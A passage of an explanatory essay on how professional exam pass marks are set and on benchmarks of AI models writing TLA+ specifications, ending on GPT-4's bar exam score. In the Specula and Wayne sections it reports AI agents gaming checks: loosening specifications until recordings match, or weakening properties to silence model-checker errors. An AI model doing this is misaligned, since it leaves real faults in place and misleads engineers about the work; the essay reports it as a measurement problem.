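# Forecasting AI performance on professional assessments and deciding when the assessment criteria must change

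## What a professional assessment measures and how a pass mark is set

A professional assessment tests whether a person has the knowledge and skill for a line of work. The best-known kind is the licensing examination for doctors, lawyers and engineers. University assignments that lead into a profession and the tests that employers give to applicants work in much the same way. People designed all of these to measure other people, but AI language models now score well on many of them. The owners of the tests therefore need to forecast how well the next models will do and decide whether the test has to change. Both tasks require knowing what a score represents and how the pass mark was set.

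Licensing is the clearest case because it has an explicit purpose, which is to protect the public from people who cannot do the work safely. A licence is a government's permission to practise an occupation. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require one and that about 30 percent of American workers hold such jobs. Certification is usually voluntary and marks a more advanced level of practice. Both credentials typically require education and practical experience as well as an examination. The examination was never meant to be the sole basis for the decision, which matters a good deal when the candidate is software with no record of professional training.

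### From construct to score

The *construct* is the knowledge or skill that an assessment is supposed to measure, such as clinical judgment or the ability to apply law to facts. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so examiners develop the assessment in stages. They begin with a practice analysis, a survey in which practitioners report which tasks they perform, how often, and how much each matters to safe work. Test developers use the results to choose content that an examination can cover, then write the questions, which psychometricians call items.

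Examiners can score multiple-choice items by counting correct answers, but they need criteria for essays and practical work. A *criterion* states one thing a good answer must do, such as "identifies the legal rule that governs the dispute". A *rubric* gathers the criteria and assigns points to different levels of performance on each. The *score* is the number a marker reaches by applying the rubric. Scores also contain error, because markers apply the same rubric inconsistently and, where an assessment has only a few tasks, a candidate's result depends heavily on which tasks came up.

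A decision based on that number rests on four inferences, which the psychometrician Michael Kane set out in a framework that Margolis and colleagues adopt. Scoring turns a performance into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a guide to how the person would do on all the similar questions the examiners might have set. Extrapolation goes from performance on the test to performance in real work, and the last step uses the result to grant or refuse the licence. The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and testing organisations are good at the first two steps but have much less evidence for extrapolation.

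### The performance standard and the passing score

Kane distinguishes the *performance standard*, "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", from the *passing score*, the point on the score scale that represents it. People often say "the standard" when they mean the passing score. In an article for The Bar Examiner, a magazine for the people who run American bar admissions, Kane describes the performance standard as a qualitative description of the competence required. For a new lawyer, that description might be "can advise a client on a routine tenancy dispute, and recognises when a matter needs a specialist", and the passing score might be 68 out of 100.

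A pass therefore rests on two assumptions, and either can fail without the other. The descriptive assumption is that people who score 68 match the description. The policy assumption is that the description is the right one for the purpose. A developer who reports that a model scored 74 has shown that it exceeded the pass mark, but whether the model also fits the description depends on the descriptive assumption, which testing bodies have checked only on people.

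*Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018) says that standards are set, not "found", so no amount of data will reveal the one correct passing score. A mark that is too low exposes clients to bad representation, while one that is too high keeps competent people from practising and makes the public pay more for scarcer help. The paper compares setting the mark to choosing the dose of a drug. If the response rises sharply at one dose, the choice is nearly obvious, but if it rises gradually, a wide range of doses is defensible. High-stakes examinations usually resemble the second case, so a model just above a passing score may not differ in any way that matters from a model just below it.

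### The Angoff method, worked through

Licensing and certification programs usually turn a performance standard into a passing score with the *Angoff method*. Judges estimate, for each item, how likely a *minimally competent candidate*, an imagined person who just meets the performance standard, is to answer correctly. W. H. Angoff described the method briefly in a 1971 handbook chapter. His main text suggested a yes-or-no decision on each item, and a footnote suggested probabilities instead. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek found that the probability version was dominant by 1996.

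1. The test's owner assembles a panel. One common recommendation is equal numbers of experienced practitioners, recently licensed ones and educators, partly because their interests differ: established practitioners may like a high mark that keeps competitors out, and teachers may like a low one that flatters their courses.
2. The panel discusses the performance standard until its members share a picture of the minimally competent candidate. Good practice also has them sit some of the items themselves, under time limits and without the answers.
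3. Each judge takes each item in turn and estimates what share of minimally competent candidates *would* answer it correctly. How many *should* is a different and usually more flattering number.
4. Staff add up each judge's estimates. The sum is that judge's cut score.
5. The average of the judges' cut scores is the panel's recommended passing score.

Suppose three judges rate a test of five items, each worth one point. The figures are invented.

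| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| **Cut score** | **3.50** | **3.00** | **3.70** | **3.40** |

Judge A expects a minimally competent candidate to earn 3.50 points on average, Judge B 3.00 and Judge C 3.70. The panel's mean is

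(3.50 + 3.00 + 3.70) / 3 = 3.40,

or 68 percent of the five points. To see how firm that figure is, take the standard deviation of the three cut scores. They lie 0.10 above, 0.40 below and 0.30 above the mean, so

s = √[(0.10² + 0.40² + 0.30²) / (3 − 1)] = √0.13 ≈ 0.36.

The standard error of the mean divides this by the square root of the number of judges:

SE = 0.36 / √3 ≈ 0.21.

(Some accounts leave out the last division. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, gives the standard error as the judges' standard deviation, which would be 0.36 here. That number describes how far apart individual judges are, and the smaller one describes the uncertainty in their average.)

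With only three judges, a conventional 95 percent interval for the passing score runs from about 2.5 to 4.3 points, which covers most of the test's useful range. Without Judge B, the passing score would be 3.60. Rounding also has a large effect on such a short test. Nobody can score 3.40, so a candidate needs 4 out of 5, which raises the effective pass mark from 68 to 80 percent.

Real panels are larger. Cizek works through an example with 13 judges and ten items. The average rating was 72.6 percent in the first round and 73.8 percent after the judges had seen one another's ratings. The standard deviation between judges fell from 6.90 to 4.65 percentage points, which by the formula above reduces the standard error from about 1.9 points to 1.3. Cizek warns that one dominant person can produce the same convergence, so the reduction may not be an improvement. The formula also assumes that judges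 are a random sample and rate independently, and a panel that has just compared ratings meets neither condition.

The panel only recommends a pass mark. A licensing board or similar body makes the final decision, and may change the mark after considering the likely failure rate and how the harm of passing unqualified candidates compares with that of failing qualified ones.

### Other methods, and the objection to Angoff

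In two alternative methods, judges assess real candidates whose work they know. In the *borderline-group* method, the judges identify candidates on the edge of competence, and that group's median test score becomes the passing score. In the *contrasting-groups* method, they sort candidates into competent and not competent, and the passing score is often set where half of the candidates with that score are in the competent group.

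In the *bookmark* method, staff arrange the test items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of success drops below a fixed level, usually 67 percent. A statistical model then converts the marker's position into a score (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*). The method's inventors wanted to spare judges from estimating a probability for every item.

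The main objection to the Angoff method is that judges must estimate the success of an imaginary candidate. The psychometrician Ronald Berk called this a "nearly impossible cognitive task". A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education examined the method's use in a national survey of American pupils and concluded that it was "fundamentally flawed" and that the survey should drop it. Judges who qualified long ago may have forgotten how little a beginner knows and set the mark too high, while others underrate how hard candidates prepare and set it too low.

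Defenders usually reply that judges can overcome the difficulty if they are trained, practise, see how real candidates did on the items, and then rate again. The evidence is mixed. Ricker cites one study in which judges' estimates for borderline candidates differed from the actual results by only 0.03 on average, and others in which judges did poorly. Several rounds of rating do bring judges closer to agreement. But that agreement means little if the procedure itself produces it, and Ricker concedes that, after enough discussion and data, the ratings may no longer express what the judges believed.

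Stone (1995), in *Standard Setting Methods*, raises a problem with the Angoff method that training judges better would not fix. Angoff judges predict success on each item, but the sum of their predictions gives only a proportion and doesn't describe what a candidate at that score knows. Stone would rather have judges review the items in order of measured difficulty and say which content is essential.

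A licensing board has to set a pass mark somewhere, and using trained judges and a documented procedure is better than choosing a round number. That seems to be enough of a defence for ordinary use of the method, but it is weaker when the candidate is a model. Whatever skill the judges have comes from having known many beginners. They know that someone who can handle a hard question on drug interactions can nearly always take a routine history. There is no guarantee that a model's strengths go together in the same way. Its score can still be compared with the pass mark, but the mark no longer has the meaning it took from the judges' picture of a human candidate.

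### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Uneven strengths matter most when a test has several parts. Under a *compensatory rule*, such as one based on the average or total score, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Under a *conjunctive rule*, a candidate must pass each part.

A hypothetical examination has three parts, each marked out of 100, and a pass mark of 60. A compensatory rule applies the pass mark to the average, while a conjunctive rule applies it to each part. A human candidate who scores 62, 65 and 61 passes under both rules. A model scores 98 on legal knowledge, 85 on drafting and 30 on spotting what the client has failed to mention. Its average of 71 is higher than the human's and passes under the compensatory rule, but it fails under the conjunctive rule because it scored below 60 on the third part.

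A total score can hide missing skills even when the test takers are people. Cizek and colleagues point out that when a total score decides the category, some test takers will almost always lack skills listed in their category's description. An Angoff passing score for a whole test has the same limitation because it is a sum over items. Examiners who want a conjunctive rule, under which candidates must pass every part, have to set a passing score for each part.

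Licensing bodies do not always want a conjunctive rule, which requires candidates to pass every part, because it fails more competent people by accident. If a competent candidate has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of three parts, the chance of passing all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Retakes have the opposite effect, because they give people below the standard more chances to pass. Somebody slightly below it, with an independent 30 percent chance at each sitting, has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five. Licensing bodies already face this problem with candidates who retake repeatedly, and a developer can run a model five times in a few hours. A report that a model "passed" therefore means little without the pass rule and the number of attempts. The bar examination is the best-documented example of how much the choice of pass mark matters.

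### Three conclusions from a model's pass

When a model passes, people draw at least three different conclusions: candidates could use the model to cheat, the model could do the job, or the job itself has changed. These conclusions need different evidence, but people treat them as the same claim in public debate. A test owner who confuses them is likely to fix the wrong thing.

**Candidates could use a model to cheat.** The risk depends on whether they have access to it during the test. Even a model that passes in a laboratory is no threat to an examination in a supervised hall where candidates hand in their phones. When the test is taken at home, a model that fails the whole paper may still be a serious threat if it is good at the part where a candidate is weak. The useful evidence is therefore an experiment that compares candidates with and without the model under the test's real conditions,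 together with any odd response times or answer patterns in the test's own records. The exposure is growing. Margolis and colleagues describe unsupervised testing at home as becoming the norm in programmes that check professionals throughout their careers.

Examiners can respond to cheating by tightening security. They can check identities, supervise the room, or withdraw the remote option, as the accountancy body ACCA has done for most of its examinations. These measures don't imply that the content is out of date. If the construct is still worth measuring in an unaided person, the content can stay the same under better security.

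**The model could do the job.** This claim requires extrapolating from exam performance to practice, which is the weakest step in the argument even for human candidates. The ideal evidence would show that only people who pass perform competently in practice. Nobody can collect this evidence for licences, because people who fail never get to practise. Where certification is voluntary, researchers can compare certified and uncertified practitioners, and the evidence is respectable. Margolis and colleagues cite studies in which board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, and in which heart-attack patients treated by certified internists or cardiologists had 19 percent lower mortality.

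These correlations are among doctors, though, and the examination measured differences within a group who had all been through medical school and supervised practice, which a model has not. The model's training data may also have included the questions. When a human candidate has seen the items in advance, examiners treat the score as a measure of something other than the construct, and a model's score would have a similar problem.

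A better test of the claim would have models do samples of the work itself, including tasks that examiners leave out because they are hard to mark, and would compare the results with those of practitioners. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human side of such comparisons must become more rigorous and transparent for them to mean much. Policymakers face a similar problem when a company announces "human-level performance" on graduate examinations. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to narrow tests being used to support broad claims, and urges policymakers to demand evidence that fits the claim.

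If the evidence holds up, it is mainly up to employers, regulators and insurers to decide which tasks to hand over to AI, who should supervise them, and who pays when something goes wrong. The passing score for human candidates need not change.

**The job has changed.** A model's score is weak evidence of this, because a model might pass an examination while hardly anybody in the profession uses it, and a much weaker tool might already do half of a junior's work. The evidence has to come from practitioners, through a practice analysis that asks what they now do, what they have stopped doing, and which errors they have to catch. Margolis and colleagues advise repeating such an analysis about every seven to ten years. AI can change a great deal in that time, but an event can also trigger a narrower review. When guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the organisers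 of the American medical licensing examination reviewed the related items.

If the work has changed, the content or conditions of the test should change too, and sometimes that means allowing candidates to use the tool. Doctors, for example, consult electronic reference works for about 30 percent of their patients. In a randomised experiment, Lipner and colleagues gave physicians access to one during a timed test of clinical judgment. Access did not harm their performance, and the test still measured the same construct. The time limit was important, because the researchers thought that without it the test might measure the ability to look things up, and a non-physician could pass. An AI model is harder to accommodate than a reference work because it can supply judgment as well as facts, and it answers so quickly that a time limit does little to restrict its use. An examiner who allows one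 has to decide again what construct the test should measure, and then set a new passing score, because the judges who set the old one were imagining a candidate who worked alone.

The remedies can also conflict. In a profession that now works with AI all day, banning every device protects an examination from cheating but makes it less representative of the work, while allowing a model makes it more representative but easier to cheat on. Some examiners may need one part that candidates take unaided and another that they take with the tools of the job. They may also need a conjunctive rule, which requires candidates to pass both parts, so that skill with the tools cannot make up for ignorance of the subject.

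## Testing whether AI can write formal specifications

Samples of real work are usually hard to mark, but software can do most of the marking for formal specifications. A *formal specification* is a description of what a system must do, written in a mathematical language that software can check. Engineers write them mainly for systems in which many things happen at once, such as a database with copies on several machines. Some faults in these systems appear only when events happen in a rare order, which ordinary testing may never produce.

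Few engineers can write formal specifications. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that their earlier specifications of two real systems took months, because the writer has to understand both the system and the specification language, and keep up with changes in the code. A model that could write specifications reliably would save experts a great deal of time.

### A spinlock in TLA+

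The usual language for specifying such systems is TLA+. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which an AI model receives the source code of a real system and must write a TLA+ specification of it. The simplest system in the benchmark is a spinlock from the Asterinas operating system. A spinlock protects data shared by several threads, which are streams of instructions that a program runs side by side. Only one thread may hold the lock at a time. Any other thread that needs the lock keeps trying to take it, or "spins", until the holder releases it.

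A TLA+ specification consists of variables, a starting state and a set of actions that change the variables. In the paper's example, which an AI agent wrote, one variable records whether the lock is free and another records what each thread is doing. At the start the lock is free and every thread is idle. There are three actions:

| Action | When a thread can take it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
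| Start | The thread is idle | The thread begins trying to get the lock |
| Acquire | The thread is trying or spinning | If the lock is free, the thread takes it; otherwise the thread spins |
| Unlock | The thread holds the lock | The lock becomes free and the thread idle |

At each step any thread may take any action available to it, so the specification covers every possible order of events. The engineer then adds *invariants*, properties that must hold in every state the system can reach. The essential invariant for a lock is that at most one thread holds it at a time.

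A program called a model checker tests this by checking every state the system can reach. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, finds those states by following every possible action from the starting state. With two threads, the variables in this example have 32 combinations of values. Only 14 of them can occur, and none of those 14 has both threads holding the lock.

Suppose the specification instead split Acquire into two steps, so that a thread first checked whether the lock was free and then took it. Both threads could check while the lock was free, and both could then take it. TLC would find that sequence and print it as a counterexample. The sequence cannot happen in the Asterinas code, which checks and takes the lock in one indivisible operation. The two-step version would be a valid TLA+ description of a lock, but it would not match the Asterinas code.

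Each SysMoBench task lists the actions that a specification must include and the details it should omit, so the model only partly chooses the level of detail. For the spinlock, the specification must include the indivisible check and the spinning, and should omit details such as debugging output. Choosing what to omit is a large part of an expert's skill, so the benchmark measures a narrower set of skills than the job requires.

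### How the benchmark marks a specification

Marking has four stages, each with its own score.

| Stage | What the software checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the text is valid TLA+ | 100% if the whole file parses; otherwise ½ × (actions that parse alone ÷ all actions) |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can run it | Actions that run without error ÷ all actions in the specification |
| Conformance | Whether it agrees with the recorded behaviour of the real system | Actions in the code that replay without error ÷ all recorded kinds of action in the code |
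| Invariants | Whether the required properties hold | Invariants that hold ÷ all invariants for the system |

A specification must score 100 percent on syntax to reach the runtime stage. It must run without errors to pass that stage, but it does not need a high runtime score. An action that never occurs during the run lowers the score without causing an error.

Models have seen many TLA+ specifications in training and might do well by recalling one. The benchmark's developers met this problem when they asked Claude to specify Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd keeps the copies consistent by using Raft, a published protocol in which the machines elect a leader to decide the order of changes. According to the developers' article for SIGOPS, the Association for Computing Machinery's operating-systems group, Claude's specification parsed and ran in TLC. But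 it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about Etcd's own code.

A specification recited from memory can easily pass the first two stages, because any valid TLA+ passes the syntax check and a published specification has already run in TLC many times. Conformance is harder to pass this way because the result depends on the code. The testers add logging statements to the real system, run it, and check whether the specification allows the behaviour they recorded.

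Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates programs on different machines, failed in this way. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Sonnet's specification kept all the votes, as many textbook treatments do. When a server changed its vote, the specification kept both the old vote and the new one, so a later count could be wrong.

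The invariant stage, which comes last, seems to catch different faults from the conformance stage rather than being harder to pass. A correct textbook version of Raft satisfies Raft's general safety properties, and so does a specification in which almost nothing can happen. Models have more trouble with *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens, such as a waiting thread getting the lock. To satisfy them, a specification has to state which actions the system cannot postpone forever, and models often left this out. In the 2025 tests, the models' specifications violated 41.9 percent of the liveness properties but only 8.3 percent of the safety properties.

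The conformance score covers only what the system did while the testers were recording. In one run on another Asterinas lock, the recording contained no examples of one action. Murat Demirbas, who reviewed the benchmark on his blog in *SysMoBench* (2026), asked whether the metric also penalizes good abstraction. An expert may deliberately merge several steps of the code into one, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification coarser than the recordings could fail. The lists of required actions reduce this risk by fixing the level of detail in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

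### Results in September 2025 and May 2026

The 2025 paper tested four models. Each received the source code and the task's requirements, and could revise its answer up to three times if it did not parse or run. Each model had five attempts, and the best one was scored. On the spinlock, which has 213 lines of code, all four got full marks for syntax and runtime. The results were very different on Etcd's Raft code, which has 2,159 lines. The table gives percentages.

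| Model | Spinlock conformance | Spinlock invariants | Etcd syntax | Etcd runtime | Etcd conformance | Etcd invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 7.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 100 | 47.9 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 85.7 | 50 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 100 | 50 | – | – | – |

Three of the four models could not write a valid specification of Etcd. Some mixed TLA+ with Python, and DeepSeek-R1 often used mathematical symbols where TLA+ requires plain keyboard characters. The scores of 50 percent mean that every action parsed on its own but the whole file did not.

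Sonnet's conformance score of 7.7 percent would correspond to one correct action out of 13. When the researchers used Sonnet in a different agent, which translated the code statement by statement, the score rose to 15.4 percent, or two out of 13. The doubled score may therefore represent only one more correct action. Sonnet scored far higher on invariants than on conformance under both methods, so a specification can evidently satisfy most of the invariants while bearing little resemblance to the system.

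In May 2026 the developers reported a rerun with 11 newer models on 11 systems. Most models now scored close to 100 percent on syntax, while runtime scores ranged from 30 to 92 percent. Scores averaged about 46 percent for conformance and 41 percent for invariants. Gemini 3.1 reached 81 percent on invariants, and the weakest model scored 16 percent. The models no longer had much trouble with simple locks. On the large distributed systems, the specifications that ran scored between 10 and 50 percent on conformance and invariants.

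The 8 percent figure is one model's score on one hard system, while the 46 percent figure is an average over 11 systems, several of which are simple locks, so the two figures don't show that conformance rose.

The developers also changed how they measure conformance. In 2025 they replayed each recording from start to finish. They now split it into single steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and test each step separately. Suppose a specification gets only the third of ten steps wrong. A replay from the start stops at that step, so the specification gets no credit for actions that first occur later. Testing the steps separately gives it credit for the other nine, so the same specification could score much higher under the new method.

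The test setup also affects scores. A best-of-five score is usually higher than the score of a typical attempt. The marking software has changed too. According to the documentation for sys-intelligence's *SysMoBench*, a coding agent now carries out the conformance test and helps to translate the invariants. In 2025, a language model only matched names and filled in templates.

The improvement in syntax is much easier to believe. In 2025, three of four models failed to produce valid TLA+ for Etcd. By May 2026, models reliably scored at or near 100 percent, even on the complex systems. The syntax stage has reached its *ceiling*, the point where a test no longer separates strong performers.

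### What would count as a pass

The documentation gives weights for combining the four stages into a total: 0.15 for syntax, 0.15 for runtime, and 0.35 each for conformance and invariants. Anyone who wanted to turn the total into a pass or fail would need a pass rule. Take illustrative scores of 100, 80, 46 and 41, the last two being the averages from May 2026. The total is

0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.35 × 46 + 0.35 × 41 = 15 + 12 + 16.1 + 14.35 = 57.45.

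These scores pass under a compensatory rule with a pass mark of 50 percent, which lets good syntax make up for poor conformance. They fail under a conjunctive rule that requires 50 percent at every stage, because the last two scores are below that mark.

The compensatory rule is more lenient than it looks. Full marks for syntax and runtime give a specification 30 points, so it can reach 50 by averaging about 29 percent on conformance and invariants. As syntax scores approach the maximum, nearly every model gets the same 15 points for syntax, which then no longer distinguishes one model from another.

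Neither rule has much justification without a stated purpose for the specification. An engineer who wants a first draft to correct may find 46 percent conformance useful. One who wants to find bugs needs much more, because a fault that TLC finds in an inaccurate specification may not exist in the real code. A conjunctive rule with a high pass mark for conformance would suit bug-finding better. A pass mark for syntax would be almost redundant, since a specification that fails to parse never reaches the later stages.

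### Specula's full marks

Specula, an AI agent built by SysMoBench's developers, already meets the strictest version of such a rule. They reported in their SIGOPS article that it achieved full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's tasks.

Specula runs on general coding agents such as Claude Code and adds tools and a fixed procedure. It first works out what properties the system should have from the code, its documentation and past bug reports. It then writes a TLA+ specification, adds logging to the real system, and compares the recorded behaviour with the specification. If they disagree, the agent repairs the specification or the logging and tries again. Once they agree, the model checker TLC searches for violations of the invariants, and the agent tries to reproduce each violation in the real code.

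Specula therefore uses the same kind of conformance check that the benchmark later uses to mark it. This is legitimate, since human engineers also test and revise. But a model produced the score with tools and many rounds of correction, so it is not comparable with the 46 percent average for language models. It also does not continue the 2025 results, because the agent that translated Etcd statement by statement in the original paper was an early version of Specula. According to specula-org, which publishes the code, the developers have since archived that version.

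Repeated correction also makes it possible to game the test. Cheng and colleagues found that agents tend to fix a failed comparison by making the specification too permissive. A specification that lets a server vote for any candidate, for example, will accept every recorded election, even though the real system forbids many of those votes. Specula counters this by also checking each repaired specification against the protocol's invariants. In one case, the agent made a specification of Kudu, a data store, match the recordings by letting a server overwrite its log unconditionally. TLC then found that a delayed message could erase a committed entry.

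The best evidence for Specula comes from outside the benchmark. Its developers applied it to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. They had reported 89 of these by July 2026, and the systems' maintainers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Runs took about 1.5 to 10 hours. Confirmed bugs are much closer than a benchmark score to what an employer would want from a specification, although they don't show how many bugs the specification missed.

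### How the test setup changes the score

In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, software developer Jean-Jacques Dubray (2026) tried to separate a model's ability from the conditions of the test. He gave SysMoBench tasks to four Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable. He had them write most of the specifications in JavaScript, which is far more common than TLA+ in training data.

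The required format made the largest difference. Dubray first asked for specifications in a software pattern he had designed, which has several interacting parts. Haiku's conformance score on the spinlock averaged 28.6 percent. He then asked for a single function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. With the same language, Haiku and the other three models all scored 100 percent. The other three had averaged between 50 and 81 percent in the more complicated format.

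The wording of the prompt mattered more for some models than for others. When Dubray kept the complicated format but added a short description of the lock's behaviour, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 50 to 100 percent and Fable 5's from 58 to 96 percent. Opus 4.8 and Haiku improved much less.

Faults in the testing software can look like failures by the model. Dubray also asked each model for a TLA+ specification of the spinlock, and at first TLC could run only one of the four. Two contained an expression that TLC cannot evaluate, and adding one line to the prompt prevented this. The fourth failed because the testing software had not produced a usable configuration file. Someone who saw only the pass rate might have concluded that three of the models could not write TLA+.

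Scoring methods can also give too much credit. Haiku's TLA+ specification treated "acquire the lock" as only requesting it. The benchmark's marking agent accepted that reading and gave the specification 19 out of 19, which a marker with a fixed definition of the action would not have done. In the JavaScript test, 6 of the 28 recorded steps left the lock unchanged, so a specification that does nothing would score 21.4 percent, the same as Haiku's first attempt. A deliberately loose TLA+ specification, which let any thread end up with the lock, passed all 28 steps when the marker checked only that the right outcome was possible, but passed 11 when the marker required that no other outcome be possible.

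The remaining failures may still be real mistakes rather than artefacts. Dubray used the simple format again for Etcd, where the models had to reproduce 97 recorded steps. Each model wrote five specifications, and none of the 20 passed all four stages. Most failed on the voting rules. Four of Fable 5's five specifications reproduced every step but failed an invariant, because they relied on the leader never sending a certain kind of invalid message. After one round of feedback, six of the 20 passed all four stages, four by Fable 5 and two by Opus 4.8.

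Feedback could also make a specification worse. Three of Sonnet's five rewrites fixed the reported errors but broke much of what had worked. In one of them, the number of correct steps fell from 95 to 59. A tester who rechecked only the reported errors would have counted these rewrites as improvements.

These are small samples from one company's models, and individual scores changed by up to eight points when Dubray repeated the spinlock test. His follow-up, *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), tested seven models from two companies on the payment software of a restaurant he owns, and again found that format mattered more than language. But this task was harder, and only the strongest models reached the top score even in the simple format. When models already reach the top score on a test, giving them a harder system to specify can therefore make the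 test informative again, with no change to the marking method.

The recordings in the payment study came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. One experiment with the company's own test service showed that the emulator and the restaurant's code contained the same mistake about the service's replies. A specification could therefore match every recording and still be wrong about the real service.

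### The zeros in the Loyola study

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Loyola University Chicago, reported much lower scores on a different task. The researchers gave 30 models the English comments from published specifications, without any source code, and had them write the TLA+. Only 8.6 percent of attempts were semantically correct, which here means that they passed TLC. The researchers had no running system to compare the specifications with, so a pass is not evidence of conformance.

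The 8.6 percent figure covers only 25 of the 30 models, all of them open-weight (anybody can download them). Each tried 26 specifications, and 56 of the 650 attempts passed TLC. These attempts used "progressive" prompts, which guided the model through the parts of a specification in turn. The same models made another 1,950 attempts with three other kinds of prompt, and none passed. One kind gave the models three worked examples. The other two gave them part of the human-written specification to complete, which ought to have been easier than starting from nothing.

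The zeros are probably due largely to the test setup. Bisharat and colleagues classify between 97 and 99 percent of the failures under these prompts as infrastructure problems, such as TLC failing to find a module the specification needed. But those percentages cannot be right. With the worked examples, 477 of 650 attempts failed the syntax check and should never have reached TLC. That leaves 173 attempts, but the paper lists 159 missing modules and 18 faulty configuration files, a total of 177. The discrepancy is larger for the two completion prompts, which each have over 150 missing modules but fewer than 100 specifications that parsed.

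The results for individual models also suggest a fault in the setup. With worked examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 22 specifications that parsed, and none passed TLC. With progressive prompts, 15 parsed and 14 of them passed. A change of prompt alone seems unlikely to have raised the pass rate from zero to 93 percent of the specifications that parsed.

Five proprietary models received only the worked examples and passed in 15 of 130 attempts, with GPT-5 accounting for seven of the passes. This contradicts the paper's claim that only progressive prompts led to success. Bisharat and colleagues repeat that claim on their laboratory's website.

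The 8.6 percent itself looks sounder, but it doesn't separate specifications that failed to parse from those that parsed but failed TLC. Of the 650 attempts with progressive prompts, 162 parsed, and about a third of those passed TLC, so syntax was the larger obstacle for these models. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models from 2025, and by the time the study appeared in July 2026, syntax was largely no longer the main obstacle for the leading models.

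A tester can guard against false zeros by running a specification known to be correct through the same setup before testing any model. If that specification fails, the fault is in the setup. Cheng, Tang and colleagues did this for SysMoBench with ten variants of correct specifications, all of which got full marks. Dubray did it for Etcd with a specification he wrote by hand.

### Properties that cannot fail

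SysMoBench supplies the invariants, but an engineer who asks a model for a specification often wants it to propose the properties as well. Hillel Wayne, a writer and consultant who teaches TLA+, has criticised models for writing properties that are trivially true. An example would be "the lock is either free or held", which TLC will confirm for any lock, working or broken, so the engineer learns nothing from the result. Wayne doubted that this weakness would last.

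In his newsletter, Computer Things, Wayne describes a related problem with repairs. When TLC exposed a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes acts first, the agent often changed the property to allow race conditions or added a rule that they never happen. Either change removes the error message but leaves the fault in the real system. Wayne adds that some of the agent's other repairs were good.

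People also write weak properties. Dubray took a correct spinlock specification and disabled its release action. The broken version still satisfied all three of the expert-written invariants in his test, because mutual exclusion holds easily when no thread ever gives up the lock. He then added a check that a held lock can always become free again, and the broken version failed it. Breaking a specification on purpose is an easy way to test whether a property can fail at all, and it works equally well on properties written by people and by models.

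There is already some evidence that Wayne was right to expect improvement. In the June 2026 blog post *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant and caught a real, unfixed etcd bug*, a developer describes giving recordings from a small Etcd program to a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, without giving it any properties to check. The tool wrote a specification and an invariant, and TLC found a violation. The violation matched an open bug report from April 2026, too recent for the model to have seen in training. This is a single case, and the developer chose the program.

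Specula provides broader evidence. Its agents must cite the code, document or bug report they derived each property from, and the properties sometimes differ greatly from the textbook versions. Raft normally requires a majority of servers to have saved a change to disk before the system reports it as committed. MongoDB's developers deliberately relaxed this rule to make writes faster. Specula found their decision in the project's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant that matches what MongoDB promises. Of the 249 bugs Specula found across all systems, 200 were discovered when TLC reported a violation, which a trivially true property can never produce.

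## Pass marks for a model in law and medicine

Software can check a formal specification against recordings of the real system. No comparable check exists for legal advice or prescriptions, so judging whether a model is good enough at either requires a pass mark from another source. In 2023 OpenAI used the pass mark from the American bar examination. Utah is instead writing a standard for one AI system and one task, renewing prescriptions.

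### GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Examination

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Examination to license lawyers. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical tasks in which candidates work only from the documents they receive. Each half is scaled to 200 points and examiners add the two scores, so the rule is compensatory. Each state sets its own pass mark out of 400, most commonly 270.

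When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 on the bar exam. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* put the score at 297, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had run the test with colleagues. For the multiple-choice half, they told the model to answer as if taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. They tried two prompts and three settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and ran each combination three times. GPT-4 got 75.7 percent right, which converts to 158 points. Lawyers on the team marked the written half and gave it 140.

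OpenAI also said that this score put GPT-4 in about the top 10 percent of test takers, and the press repeated the claim widely. Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. OpenAI's technical report gave none, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The most likely source is an unofficial conversion chart based on the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

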